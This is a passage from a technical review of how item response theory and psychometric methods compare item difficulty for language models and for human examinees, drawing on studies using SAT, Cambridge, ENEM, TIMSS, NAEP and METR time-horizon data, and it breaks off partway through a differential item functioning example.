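The observers average 0.28 across the four sets. Five small or older models (two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3 and Phi-3.5) average 0.11, and the other 16 average 0.34. Among those 16, more capable models don't reliably give better ratings. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while the later and more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. GPT-5 was the best observer in medicine but third from last in SAT mathematics, at 0.25.

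One reason is that GPT-5 rates nearly everything as easy. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, an overlapping team, asked several models to label 217 reading and writing items from a college admission test. Their percentages for GPT-5 convert to these counts:

| Difficulty for students | GPT-5: easy | GPT-5: medium | GPT-5: hard |
|---|---|---|---|
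| Easy | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 67 | 8 | 0 |
| Hard | 37 | 28 | 0 |

GPT-5 labeled 36 items medium, the other 181 easy, and none hard. Of the medium items, 28 were hard for students and none was easy. The rank correlation is 0.46, not much below the maximum of 0.57 possible with only 36 items ranked above the rest. So the distinctions GPT-5 made were mostly right, and its main problem was that it made too few. The newer GPT-5.4 had the same problem and labeled only three of the 65 hard items as hard.

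Li and colleagues also tried telling the models to rate items as a weak, average or strong student, but no role helped consistently. Wang, Jiao and colleagues report that the weak-student prompt raised GPT-5's correlation on the SAT reading and writing items from 0.38 to 0.50, because GPT-5 began to rate some items as hard. The same prompt slightly lowered the correlation for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

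Averaging a model's ratings over all the prompts raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to noise canceling out rather than to the models imitating students successfully. Averaging also helps on the SAT items by breaking many of the ties, since the average of four three-level ratings can take nine values. Ties can't explain the whole gain, because the models already rated the Cambridge items on a scale from 1 to 100, and GPT-5's correlation still rose by 0.16 there.

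The models' difficulty ratings agree more with one another than with human difficulty, especially among the stronger models. Li and colleagues call this a "machine consensus". It limits what a test designer can gain by pooling models, because averaging removes only the errors that the models do not share. In SAT mathematics, pooling raised the correlation with human difficulty from 0.56 for the best single model to 0.66 for the best 14, but adding weaker models then lowered it. In medicine, adding models lowered the correlation almost immediately. The researchers ranked the models by their agreement with human difficulty before pooling them, so a designer without human data could not count on reaching 0.66.

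Results from another country and exam are no better. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate, as observers, the difficulty of 1,031 items from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. They tried up to eight prompts per model and compared the ratings with the official difficulty parameters, which come from a three-parameter IRT model. Each model's best prompt gave a correlation between 0.10 and 0.37. The highest correlations for single subjects were between 0.40 and 0.45, but these are the best of 76 combinations of model and prompt, so they partly reflect luck.

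All ten models underestimated difficulty. On a ten-point scale, OpenAI's o3 was about three points too low on average, GPT-4o nearly two, and most of the others about one. Giving every item the same average rating would have produced a smaller typical error (1.19 points) than any of the models did (1.40 at best). Brant and colleagues could correct much of the underestimate by adding a constant to each model's ratings, but that would not improve the models' poor ordering of the items.

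Two features of the study probably lower the correlations somewhat. First, the researchers translated the items into English and replaced pictures with written descriptions, which affected 38 percent of the items. Second, in a three-parameter model, the item with the higher difficulty parameter isn't always the one that fewer students get right, so even perfect predictions of the proportion correct would not match the official parameters exactly.

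### Models as actors

All 21 models answered the same items, so the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as a count of wrong answers would. The actor row in the table is therefore the rank correlation between human difficulty and the number of models that got each item wrong. It averages 0.28, the same as the average observer.

Li and colleagues write that the actor correlations are "even worse" than those from explicit ratings, which is true only in comparison with the better observers. But the actor figures already pool 21 models, so pooled ratings seem a fairer comparison, and the actor correlations are lower than those. In SAT mathematics, the actor correlation is 0.39, compared with up to 0.66 for pooled observers.

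A model's difficulty ratings also don't predict its own mistakes well. On average, a model rated an item it answered wrongly as harder than one it answered correctly in 56 percent of such pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. The figure for GPT-5 was 67 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that models lack insight into their own limits. This conclusion goes a little far, because the models were asked to rate difficulty on an exam scale for students, not to predict which items they themselves would miss.

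Many items give almost no information about what models find hard, because nearly every model solves them. The first two rows below are from Li and colleagues, and the third follows from them by subtraction.

| Items that at least about 90 percent of models solved | Medicine | Cambridge reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among all items | 76% | 36% | 46% | 55% |
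| Among the third hardest for people | 70% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Among the other two thirds | 78% | 42% | 56% | 66% |

In three of the sets, items that people find hard are only about half as likely as other items to be solved by nearly every model, so human and model difficulty are coarsely related. In medicine they are hardly related. Items that are easy for people but hard for models are very rare in every set. Of the third of items that people find easiest, at most 1.3 percent were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models.

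If strong models could answer as weak students do, their mistakes would help show which items are hard. Li and colleagues tried this with prompts such as "You are a weak student with low-level math proficiency," but accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. With a weak-student prompt, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.4 percent in SAT mathematics, while GPT-4.1's rose from 88.8 to 91.5 percent in SAT reading and writing. The researchers deliberately did not describe how a weak student behaves, so they tested only the simplest kind of prompt, not more elaborate ways to simulate whole populations of students.

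### What near-perfect scores do to a correlation

Some of the disagreement between people and actors must be noise. If N equally able respondents each have a probability p of answering an item correctly, the standard error of the item's difficulty in logits is roughly

$$SE \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

For 300 students at 70 percent correct, the standard error of an item's difficulty is 1/√63, or 0.13. For 21 models at 95 percent correct, it is 1.0, nearly eight times as large. The error is larger because there are fewer models than students and because each model's answer is less informative when nearly all answers are right.

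An error of one logit can put many items in the wrong order. Suppose each of the 21 models has a 95 percent chance of answering one item correctly and an 87 percent chance on a second item that is one logit harder. The harder item will get at least as many right answers as the easier one about 28 percent of the time. This would almost never happen with 300 students, whose chances on two such items might be 70 and 46 percent.

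Errors in either list of difficulties lower the correlation between them. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of σ in both groups, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + SE_{\text{people}}^2} \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + SE_{\text{models}}^2}}$$

With σ = 1 and the two standard errors above, the square root is √(0.98 × 0.50), or 0.70. So even if the true item difficulties for people and models were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would be about 0.7.

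This limit is probably too strict for the data from Li and colleagues, because only their best models score around 95 percent. Averaged over all 21 models, accuracy was 89 percent in medicine and between 76 and 83 percent in the other sets, which would put the limit nearer 0.8 in medicine and slightly higher elsewhere. Even if the limit were 0.7 throughout, dividing the actor correlations by it would give 0.19 for medicine, 0.44 for Cambridge reading, 0.43 for SAT reading and writing, and 0.55 for SAT mathematics. Chance errors therefore don't explain most of the disagreement. The observer correlations are just as weak on average, and chance errors don't directly affect them, because an observer can rate an item as hard without getting anything wrong.

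The formula covers only random error, but near-perfect scores may also introduce systematic error. As models get better at mathematics, a growing share of their remaining errors may come from defects in the item or the scoring, such as a correct answer being marked wrong because of its format. There are hints of this in SAT mathematics, where all the stronger models scored between 90 and 95 percent, and GPT-5, at 92.4 percent, scored slightly below the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Such errors would have little to do with what students find hard, and adding more models of the same strength would not reduce their effect.

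In a Korean study, the difficulty of items for a model followed their difficulty for people less closely as the model improved. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, collected 339 mathematics items from the national college entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees. They ran models with limited reasoning, often forcing an immediate answer, and then with full reasoning. For each model, they fitted a line relating its error rate on each item to the students' error rate. A slope of 1 means that if students' error rate is 10 percentage points higher on one item than on another, the model's is also 10 points higher on average.

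Full reasoning lowered the slope from 0.74 to 0.14 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 0.81 to 0.32 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly every item with full reasoning and had a slope of 0.01. The slope for the small Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 0.44 to 0.88 because reasoning let it solve some items it otherwise could not. A model's errors can follow human difficulty only when the items are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

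Accuracy on an item, averaged over all the models, correlated with the students' error rate at −0.52 with limited reasoning and about −0.42 with full reasoning. The students' error rates have almost no sampling error, but many models got fewer than one item in ten right when they had to answer at once, so their accuracies showed a floor effect instead of a ceiling effect. Park and colleagues also removed the answer options from items that had been multiple choice for the students. Even so, a correlation of about 0.5 between human and model difficulty seems plausible for school mathematics, and it is close to the corrected value of 0.55 for the SAT.

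### Thousands of models and no human answers

More models would solve the problem of random error. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate Rasch model to each of six datasets, using existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results for language models. Each dataset had between 4,354 and 5,870 models as respondents and between 756 and 12,032 items. By the formula above, an item that 95 percent of 4,354 models solve has a standard error of only 0.07. Many of the models are presumably variants of the same few originals, so the real precision is lower, but still far better than with 21 models.

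Kordi and colleagues studied whether training on easy items helps models with hard ones, so they needed to estimate how difficult each item is for models. As a check, they compared these estimates with several measures that other researchers use for human difficulty. For ARC, a set of school science questions, these included grade level, expert ratings from 1 to 3, and two classifications of the thinking a question requires. All correlated only weakly with model difficulty. For MMLU-Pro, a broad collection of exam questions, most correlations were near zero or negative.

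Length was no better as a general predictor of model difficulty. Answer length correlated with model difficulty at 0.56 in MATH, a set of competition problems, which was the highest correlation in the study, but at −0.28 in MMLU-Pro. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and at −0.08 in MATH.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for models differs from what people consider hard. But none of their measures of human difficulty comes from people answering the items. Grade level reflects when schools teach a topic, and a fifth-grade question can be hard for most fifth graders. Expert ratings are a closer measure, but Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that they match difficulties estimated from students' answers only weakly. If expert ratings correlated at 0.4 with true human difficulty, they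 would also correlate at 0.4 with model difficulty even if models found exactly the same items hard as people do.

The measures do not correlate consistently with one another, so they can't all be good proxies for human difficulty. The study does establish the narrower point that grade levels, expert labels and length are poor guides to what language models get wrong, so the models' own results are a better basis for choosing training data by difficulty.

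### Predicting human difficulty from a model's reasoning

A model that solves every item may still need more reasoning for some than for others. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this text varies from item to item even when all the answers are correct. *Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the text to predict how difficult items are for people, because accuracy can't distinguish between items that a model always solves.

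The researchers had two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, solve the items with a neutral prompt and with prompts to act as a weak, medium or strong student. A smaller model then sorted each sentence of the working into one of eight kinds of activity, such as reading, planning, carrying out a step or verifying. It agreed with human labels on 80 percent of sentences. From this the researchers computed 83 numbers for each piece of working: three for its length, 16 for how much text goes to each activity, and 64 for how often one activity follows another. They combined these with a numerical summary of the item's text and trained a standard prediction program on items with known human difficulty.

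The program chose the right label out of three 73 percent of the time on new SAT mathematics items. It was right 61 percent of the time when it used only the item's text, and 55 percent when it used only the length of the working. On harder items, the models wrote more and used a larger share of the text to carry out steps, often returning to analysis in between. They used a smaller share for reading, planning and verifying.

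The gain over other trained methods was large in SAT mathematics but tiny in SAT reading and writing, where the program was right 63 percent of the time and a fine-tuned RoBERTa 62 percent. All of these methods learn from human difficulties, so their success shows that the working contains information about what students find hard, but not that the same items are hard for models. A test designer would also need human data before using the method.

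The trained methods also did poorly on medicine. The best one explained 40 percent of the variance in human difficulty for the Cambridge items but only 12 percent for the medical items. That 12 percent corresponds to a correlation of at least about 0.35, roughly what GPT-5 reached as an observer with no training. So medical difficulty is hard to predict from an item's content by any method tried here, perhaps because it depends largely on which facts a particular group of students has learned. The observers' low average correlation of 0.13 is then due as much to the exam as to the models.

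Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with five reasoning models and found that both take longer on harder problems. On any given problem, however, the models wrote more when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while people spent less time on their wrong attempts. People seem to give up on problems they can't solve, whereas the models keep working, so the length of a model's working should not be treated as equivalent to a student's thinking time.

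### Discrimination

In the study with 27 people, the measure of item quality did not carry over from models to people, and it was unclear whether the small human sample was the cause. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question using the 793 Cambridge items. The published statistics include each item's classical discrimination, which is the item-total correlation.

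They compared it with 42 models under four prompts, again in both roles. As observers, the models had almost no success at predicting discrimination. The median correlation was 0.01, and the best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.17. The observers hardly agreed with one another either, so the consensus about difficulty does not extend to discrimination.

Models prompted to answer as students did somewhat better. Chen and colleagues treated each combination of model and prompt as a respondent and correlated success on each item with the score on the other items at the same level. This measure of discrimination correlated at 0.23 with human discrimination. Most of that correlation came from differences between strong and weak models, since the prompts to answer as a weaker or stronger student did not reliably produce respondents of different ability. Chen and colleagues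 judge 0.23 too weak for calibrating items.

Chen and colleagues computed the correlations above within each level of English, a precaution that Li and colleagues did not take. The Cambridge items cover four levels, from intermediate to highly advanced, and items at the lower levels discriminate better on average. If the levels were pooled, a model could therefore get a positive correlation merely by recognizing the level of a text. Average difficulty also differs between levels, from 61 points at the lowest to 78 at the highest. Li and colleagues ranked all 793 items together, so part of their 0.30 for Cambridge observers may reflect only the ability to tell an intermediate text from an advanced one.

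## Models scored on scales calibrated with people

A scale calibrated with people can show whether a language model is more able than they are, which separate calibrations can't. The item parameters stay fixed at the values estimated from people, often thousands of examinees. A single model is enough because its answers are needed only to estimate its position on the scale. Lalor, Wu and Yu scored an LSTM this way in 2016, and other researchers have since used the design with school exams and with questionnaires on which models describe themselves.

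The usual estimate is the ability at which a person would be most likely to give exactly the model's answers:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \left[x_i \ln P_i(\theta) + (1-x_i)\ln\left(1-P_i(\theta)\right)\right]$$

Here x_i is 1 if the model got item i right and 0 if it got it wrong, and P_i(θ) is the item's characteristic curve as fitted to people. In the two-parameter model, the maximum lies where

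$$\sum_i a_i x_i = \sum_i a_i P_i(\hat\theta)$$

The left side adds up the discriminations of the items the respondent got right. Two respondents who took the same test get the same estimate if these sums are equal, even if they got different numbers of items right.

### Equal scores, unequal abilities

Suppose a test has four items, all with difficulty 0, and their discriminations are 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. One respondent gets only the first two right, so the discriminations of the correctly answered items sum to 4 out of a possible 5. Another gets only the last two right, for a sum of 1. Both score 50 percent, but the first has an estimated ability of about 0.86 and the second about −0.86.

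The gap looks large, but four items can't support it. The standard error of an ability estimate in this model is roughly

$$SE(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 P_i(1-P_i)}}$$

which comes to 0.93 for each respondent. The estimates are 1.72 apart, and the standard error of the difference is 1.3, so the two respondents could easily be equally able.

Adding a guessing parameter has a different effect, which matters for multiple-choice exams. The table gives the estimated ability of a respondent who gets exactly two of four items right. All four items have discrimination 2, and two are easy (b = −1) and two are hard (b = 1). Each estimate is the average ability of the people who would give those answers in a population where ability is normally distributed. Some exam boards use this method.

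| Items answered correctly | Ability if c = 0 | Ability if c = 0.2 | Share of people with this pattern if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two easy ones | 0 | −0.08 | 26% |
| The two hard ones | 0 | −1.30 | 0.3% |

The two response patterns give the same ability estimate if the scoring ignores guessing. With five answer options, someone of low ability still gets a hard item right one time in five by guessing. When the scoring accounts for this, a respondent who misses the easy items and gets the hard ones right looks like a weak respondent who was lucky, and their estimate drops by more than a logit.

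Nguyen, Fang and Oberski (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, argue for item response theory with an example of one easy item and two hard ones. They write that getting both hard items right implies higher proficiency than getting the easy item and one hard item right. That would be true of people who had taken different tests. If two people both answered all three items, the Rasch model gives them the same ability estimate, and their ranking under the two-parameter model depends only on the items' discriminations. Adding a guessing parameter tends to give the higher estimate to the person who got the easy item right.

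### Eighth-grade mathematics in 56 populations

Nguyen, Fang and Oberski wanted to compare models with a properly sampled human population. Benchmarks for language models seldom allow this. As they point out, the human score on MMLU comes from crowd workers, and a human score on MATH comes from six university students. GSM8K's creators wrote that "a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem," but they did not design the test for middle school students or try it on a representative sample of them.

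They used the 2011 round of TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, which tested eighth graders in 56 countries and regions. Each had a random sample of about 4,000 students from 150 schools, which is large enough to keep the standard error of a country's average ability to 0.035 or less. TIMSS has released 88 of the mathematics items with their parameters. Of these, 48 are multiple-choice items that follow the three-parameter model, and 30 are open questions that follow the two-parameter model. The other 10 allow partial credit, and for these TIMSS uses an extension that gives each possible score its own probability at each ability level.

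The models were GPT-4 with Vision and Gemini-Pro-Vision, both long superseded. Nguyen and colleagues gave each model the items with 11 slightly different versions of the instructions, graded the answers by hand with the official rubrics, and estimated the model's ability under each version. They then combined each model's 11 estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

GPT-4 with Vision ranked first, ahead of the average student of every country, by both percent correct and estimated ability. A few other ranks changed on the ability scale, where Gemini-Pro-Vision rose from eighth to seventh, Chinese Taipei fell from third to fourth, and Hungary fell from 11th to 16th. More importantly, GPT-4's lead over second-placed South Korea was statistically significant by percent correct, but their confidence intervals overlapped on the ability scale.

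Even that interval is probably too narrow for the model. When an analyst weights 11 independent estimates by their precision, the standard error of the result is

$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_k 1/SE_k^2}}$$

so 11 estimates with a standard error of 0.30 each would combine into one with a standard error of 0.09. But the 11 versions used the same 88 items and differed in details such as a heading in capitals. A model will mostly repeat its right and wrong answers, so the repetitions add much less information than the formula assumes. GPT-4's lead was thus even less certain than the overlap suggests. And a model that only matches the South Korean average still does worse than about half of South Korean students.

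More than a third of the items include pictures, and one of the published answers shows how this can affect ability estimates. The item asks which number the point K marks on a number line between 26 and 28. Gemini wrongly chose 27.4 because it was the option closest to 27, without reading K's position from the picture. A student who misses this item probably has trouble with decimals, whereas Gemini may only have had trouble with the picture. Under the item parameters estimated from people, the error still lowers Gemini's estimated mathematical ability.

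The items might also have been in the models' training data. Nguyen and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the items are copyrighted and hard to extract from a PDF file, and partly because neither model recognized the items' official code numbers. The last check is weak, since a model could have memorized a question and its answer without the code printed beside it.

They also mistakenly believed that only certain years of TIMSS and its sister study of reading were ready for this kind of use, because other exam boards keep their items secret. At least two other sources, Brazil's national exam and the American NAEP, publish their items and parameters, and later studies have used both sources.

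### Brazil's national exam

ENEM is the Brazilian exam whose items Brant and colleagues had models rate for difficulty. It has 45 five-option items in each of mathematics, natural sciences, human sciences and languages. INEP, the government institute that runs the exam, scores students with the three-parameter model and publishes the item parameters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto (2025) had ten models answer the 2022 and 2023 items. They scored the models much as INEP scores students, with the same averaging method as in the table above.

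They estimated each language model's ability in two ways. The first used the official parameters to estimate one ability for the whole exam. The second used an item response model, fitted to the students' answers, with a separate ability for each of the four subjects. The table gives both sets of estimates.

| Model | Percent correct | Ability, whole exam | Mathematics | Natural sciences | Human sciences | Languages |
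|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4 | 2.74 | 2.68 | 2.64 | 2.79 | 2.32 |
| o1 | 91.7 | 2.25 | 2.34 | 2.39 | 2.06 | 1.99 |
| o3-mini | 90.5 | 2.24 | 2.37 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| o4-mini | 84.4 | 1.74 | 2.02 | 2.49 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4 | 1.27 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 1.73 | −0.42 | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.1 | 1.70 | 0.41 | 1.81 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
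| GPT-4o mini | 63.1 | 1.20 | −0.86 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1 | 0.74 | −0.62 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.5 | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.56 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

On the exam as a whole, every model scored above the 39.8 percent average of the 665,421 students who had the same booklets. In mathematics, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the two Llama models scored below the student average of 34 percent. The strongest models, such as o3, fell within the top 1 percent of students.

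The whole-exam scale ranks the models in the same order as percent correct, except that DeepSeek R1 drops from fifth to seventh, behind GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The percentages imply that R1 answered 22 more items correctly than GPT-4o mini, 21 of them in mathematics, yet its ability is only 0.07 higher. The discount on hard items explains some of this, since R1 missed a fair number of items in the easier subjects, but the difference is still very small for 21 more right answers.

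The single scale may be the problem. INEP calibrates each subject separately, so a mathematics item and a languages item that both have an official difficulty of 1 may not be equally hard. Estimating one ability for all four subjects assumes that the scales are interchangeable and that one ability underlies the whole exam. The students' answers contradict the second assumption. In the four-ability model, the correlation between abilities was 0.48 for languages and human sciences, 0.42 for mathematics and natural sciences, and below 0.30 for the other pairs.

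Scoring each subject separately solves both problems and produces most of the useful findings. For example, GPT-4o and R1 are only half a percentage point apart on the whole exam but 2.1 logits apart in mathematics. The joint model with four abilities adds little, because its estimates never differ by more than 0.12 from those Taschetto and Fileto got by scoring each subject separately.

Taschetto and Fileto call the ability scores "substantially more reliable" than percent correct, but they report no standard errors. If the items had discriminations of 2 and guessing parameters of 0.2, with difficulties spread evenly from two logits below the respondent's ability to two logits above it, the standard error would be roughly 0.14 for 180 items and 0.28 for the 45 items of one subject. It would be larger for a model like o3, because few items are hard enough to match its ability. On these assumptions,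 the gap of 0.43 between V3 and R1 is about twice its standard error and may well be real, while the gap of 0.03 between GPT-4o and V3 is too small to be evidence of a difference.

Some of the finer comparisons are also doubtful. Taschetto and Fileto describe o3-mini as much stronger than o1 in natural sciences, with abilities of 2.67 and 2.39. Both models answered 42 of 45 items correctly, so the difference depends entirely on which three items each one missed. In mathematics, Llama 4 Scout's ability is 1.42 logits above Maverick's, although Scout got two fewer items right. Scout got 12 of 44 right, and random guessing would get about nine.

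### What right and wrong leave out

A score of right or wrong doesn't show which wrong option a respondent chose, and two respondents with the same ability could make quite different mistakes. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) examined which of the five options were chosen on the 2022 ENEM. It compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a model trained on Portuguese text, with students at eight levels of socioeconomic status to see whether the models answered more like privileged or poor students.

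In every subject except mathematics, the models' answers were closer to those of students with higher status, because those students got more items right. For each student, the researchers calculated the average probability that a model would choose the student's answers. For GPT-3.5, the student's accuracy alone explained 89 percent of the variation in this average, and adding status explained no more. Locatelli and colleagues conclude that the models' answers do not represent any group of Brazilian students.

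Much of the 89 percent is arithmetic, because when a model nearly always gives the right answer, its overlap with a student nearly equals the student's score. Status could therefore have shown up only in the wrong answers they shared. The distance between models and groups also needs careful interpretation, because a group of students spreads its answers over several options, while GPT-4 put 90 percent of its probability on one option on average. A single confident student would also look unlike his group. GPT-3.5 was closest to people in all four subjects, and Locatelli and colleagues think this is because it was the least sure of its answers, at 75 percent.

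The study also shows how much a model's ability estimate on a human scale depends on the instructions it is given. GPT-4 had to answer with a single letter, without any working, and got 23 percent of the mathematics items right, barely better than guessing.

### Does a model follow the curve of an average student?

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank tested whether a model's answers are related to how difficult the items are for people. They assumed the model had the ability of an average student, rather than estimating its ability, and checked whether its probability of success varied across items as that student's would.

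The study used 18 open models from four families (Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi and Qwen 2.5), with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All the items were multiple choice with four options. There were 549 items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 (252 items in reading, 204 in history and 93 in economics). Another 504 were Cambridge reading items, at levels from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the highest).

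Säuberli and colleagues averaged each model's option probabilities over the four orderings, then fitted a separate temperature for each model on each set of items. They chose the temperature that brought the model's probabilities closest to the shares of students who chose each option. They describe the results as an upper bound because they fitted the temperature on the same items they used for testing. This probably gave the models only a slight advantage, since one temperature for a whole set of items can't adapt to any particular item. The larger problem for a test designer is that fitting the temperature requires students' answers, which a pilot without people would not have.

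NAEP sets the average student's ability at 0. Putting θ = 0 into the three-parameter formula gives the chance that such a student answers item i correctly:

$$P_i = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{a_i b_i}}$$

If a = 1 and c = 0.25, a model that resembled the average student would put about 80 percent of its probability on the right answer to an item with b = −1, and about 45 percent for an item with b = 1.

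The models' correlations with the expected chances of a correct answer were mostly low, and few were statistically significant. Neither a model's size nor its family made a clear difference. The proportions of real students who answered correctly, by contrast, correlated with the expected chances at close to 1. This is a check on the curves, and it also means that comparing a model with the student at θ = 0 is nearly the same as comparing it with the class.

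Säuberli and colleagues also made the class comparison, and could include the Cambridge items in it. The correlation between a model's probability for the right answer and the proportion of people who gave that answer was highest for the B1 reading items, where it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across the 18 models. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the variation between items. Correlations were higher for reading than for economics, and those for history varied by grade.

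In some of the fourth-grade history sets, the correlations with the expected chances were significantly negative, so models tended to be more confident in the right answer on items that pupils found harder. Models may have difficulty with the easy facts of American history, but the use of pictures could also explain the result, because history items use them more often than reading items do and these models saw only a written description. The sets are also small, so a few odd items can make a correlation negative. Because the models resemble one another far more than they resemble people, the same items can affect several models at once, and negative correlations in several models are therefore not independent evidence.

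The models did even worse at predicting students' wrong answers. Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a simple baseline that gives the right answer the same probability on every item and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. Only a few very large models, and only on the B1 items, matched the students' choices significantly better than this baseline. Large models usually identify the right answer, but their probabilities carry little information about which wrong answer will tempt a student, and adjusting the temperature can't add that information.

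Prompting does not seem to fix this. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, found no combination of model and prompt that matched the average student across subjects and grades.

### Human time in place of difficulty

The best-known human scale for language models measures difficulty in hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models software and research tasks and records how long a skilled person needs for each one. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

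$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here t is the human completion time and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the two-parameter model with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that each language model, rather than each item, has its own slope β. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 75 percent of nine-hour tasks and 25 percent of 81-hour tasks.

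The best public models have now reached that horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, estimates their horizon at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months.

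An exam board estimates an item's difficulty from how many people get it right, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person who can do it. The two measures can rank tasks differently, since almost anyone can copy out a long table given a few hours, while a good puzzle may take an expert five minutes and be too hard for most people. METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for a model, and that tasks that take people equally long are equally hard. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supported this assumption by reporting that models seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the single steps, and that human time strongly predicted their success.

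That is a much closer match between people and models than the exam studies found, but the tasks also vary far more, with some taking a person a moment and others more than a day. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty will predict success over such a range. It would be harder for human time to predict success among tasks that all take about six hours. That test would also be a fairer comparison with exam items, which all have to suit students of about the same age.

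Long tasks add further uncertainty because METR has more often guessed than measured how long they take people, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra was writing about an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks that such a model would fail. The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that their human times are also estimates. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR supposes, a horizon that depends on them is also half as long.

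In the update, METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, and task length poorly predicted whether models would succeed at them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of 27 hours therefore applies to tasks whose results a computer or a clear rule can check.

### When the answers do not fit the human curves

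A model's ability estimate predicts how it will do on the next item if its successes and failures follow the human curves. If they don't, the formula still returns the ability at which a person would be most likely to give those answers, even if they would be unlikely at any ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that failing easy items while passing much harder ones is surprising even when the final score is ordinary. The ability estimate doesn't show this pattern, but psychometricians have tests that flag respondents who produce it.

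The three-parameter model treats successes on hard items as luck, which is reasonable for people because very few can do hard items but not easy ones. In the example with four items, −1.30 is therefore a reasonable estimate for a student. But a language model might really be able to do the hard items and miss the easy ones because the easy ones come with a diagram. An estimate of −1.30 would then be far too low for its ability on the hard items, and no other single value of θ would accurately describe its ability on both kinds.

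GPT-4o's estimated ability was 1.73 on the whole ENEM exam and −0.42 in mathematics. For a mathematics item with b = 1, a = 2 and c = 0.2, the whole-exam estimate predicts an 85 percent chance of success, and the mathematics estimate predicts 24 percent. GPT-4o answered 30 percent of the mathematics items correctly.

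## Items that work differently for people and chatbots

GPT-4o's ENEM results suggest that mathematics items work differently for it than for students, but researchers can't tell from one model's answers which items are responsible, since any single miss may be due to chance. They can find those items by collecting answers from a group of people and a group of models, then testing each item for differential item functioning (DIF).

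### Matching on ability

*Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on differential item functioning (DIF), points out that two groups can differ in total score even when no item is biased. Comparing success rates is therefore not enough to find biased items. A DIF analysis compares respondents of about equal ability and tests whether their group still helps to predict their answer to an item.

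Since nobody can observe ability directly, analysts often use the rest score, which is the number of right answers on all the other items. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts respondents into strata with similar scores and compares the groups within each one. Suppose one stratum contains 100 people and 10 chatbots, with these results on the item under test:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 20 |
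| Chatbots | 5 | 5 |

The odds of a right answer are 4 to 1 for people and 1 to 1 for chatbots, so the odds ratio is 4. The method pools all the strata into a common odds ratio:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

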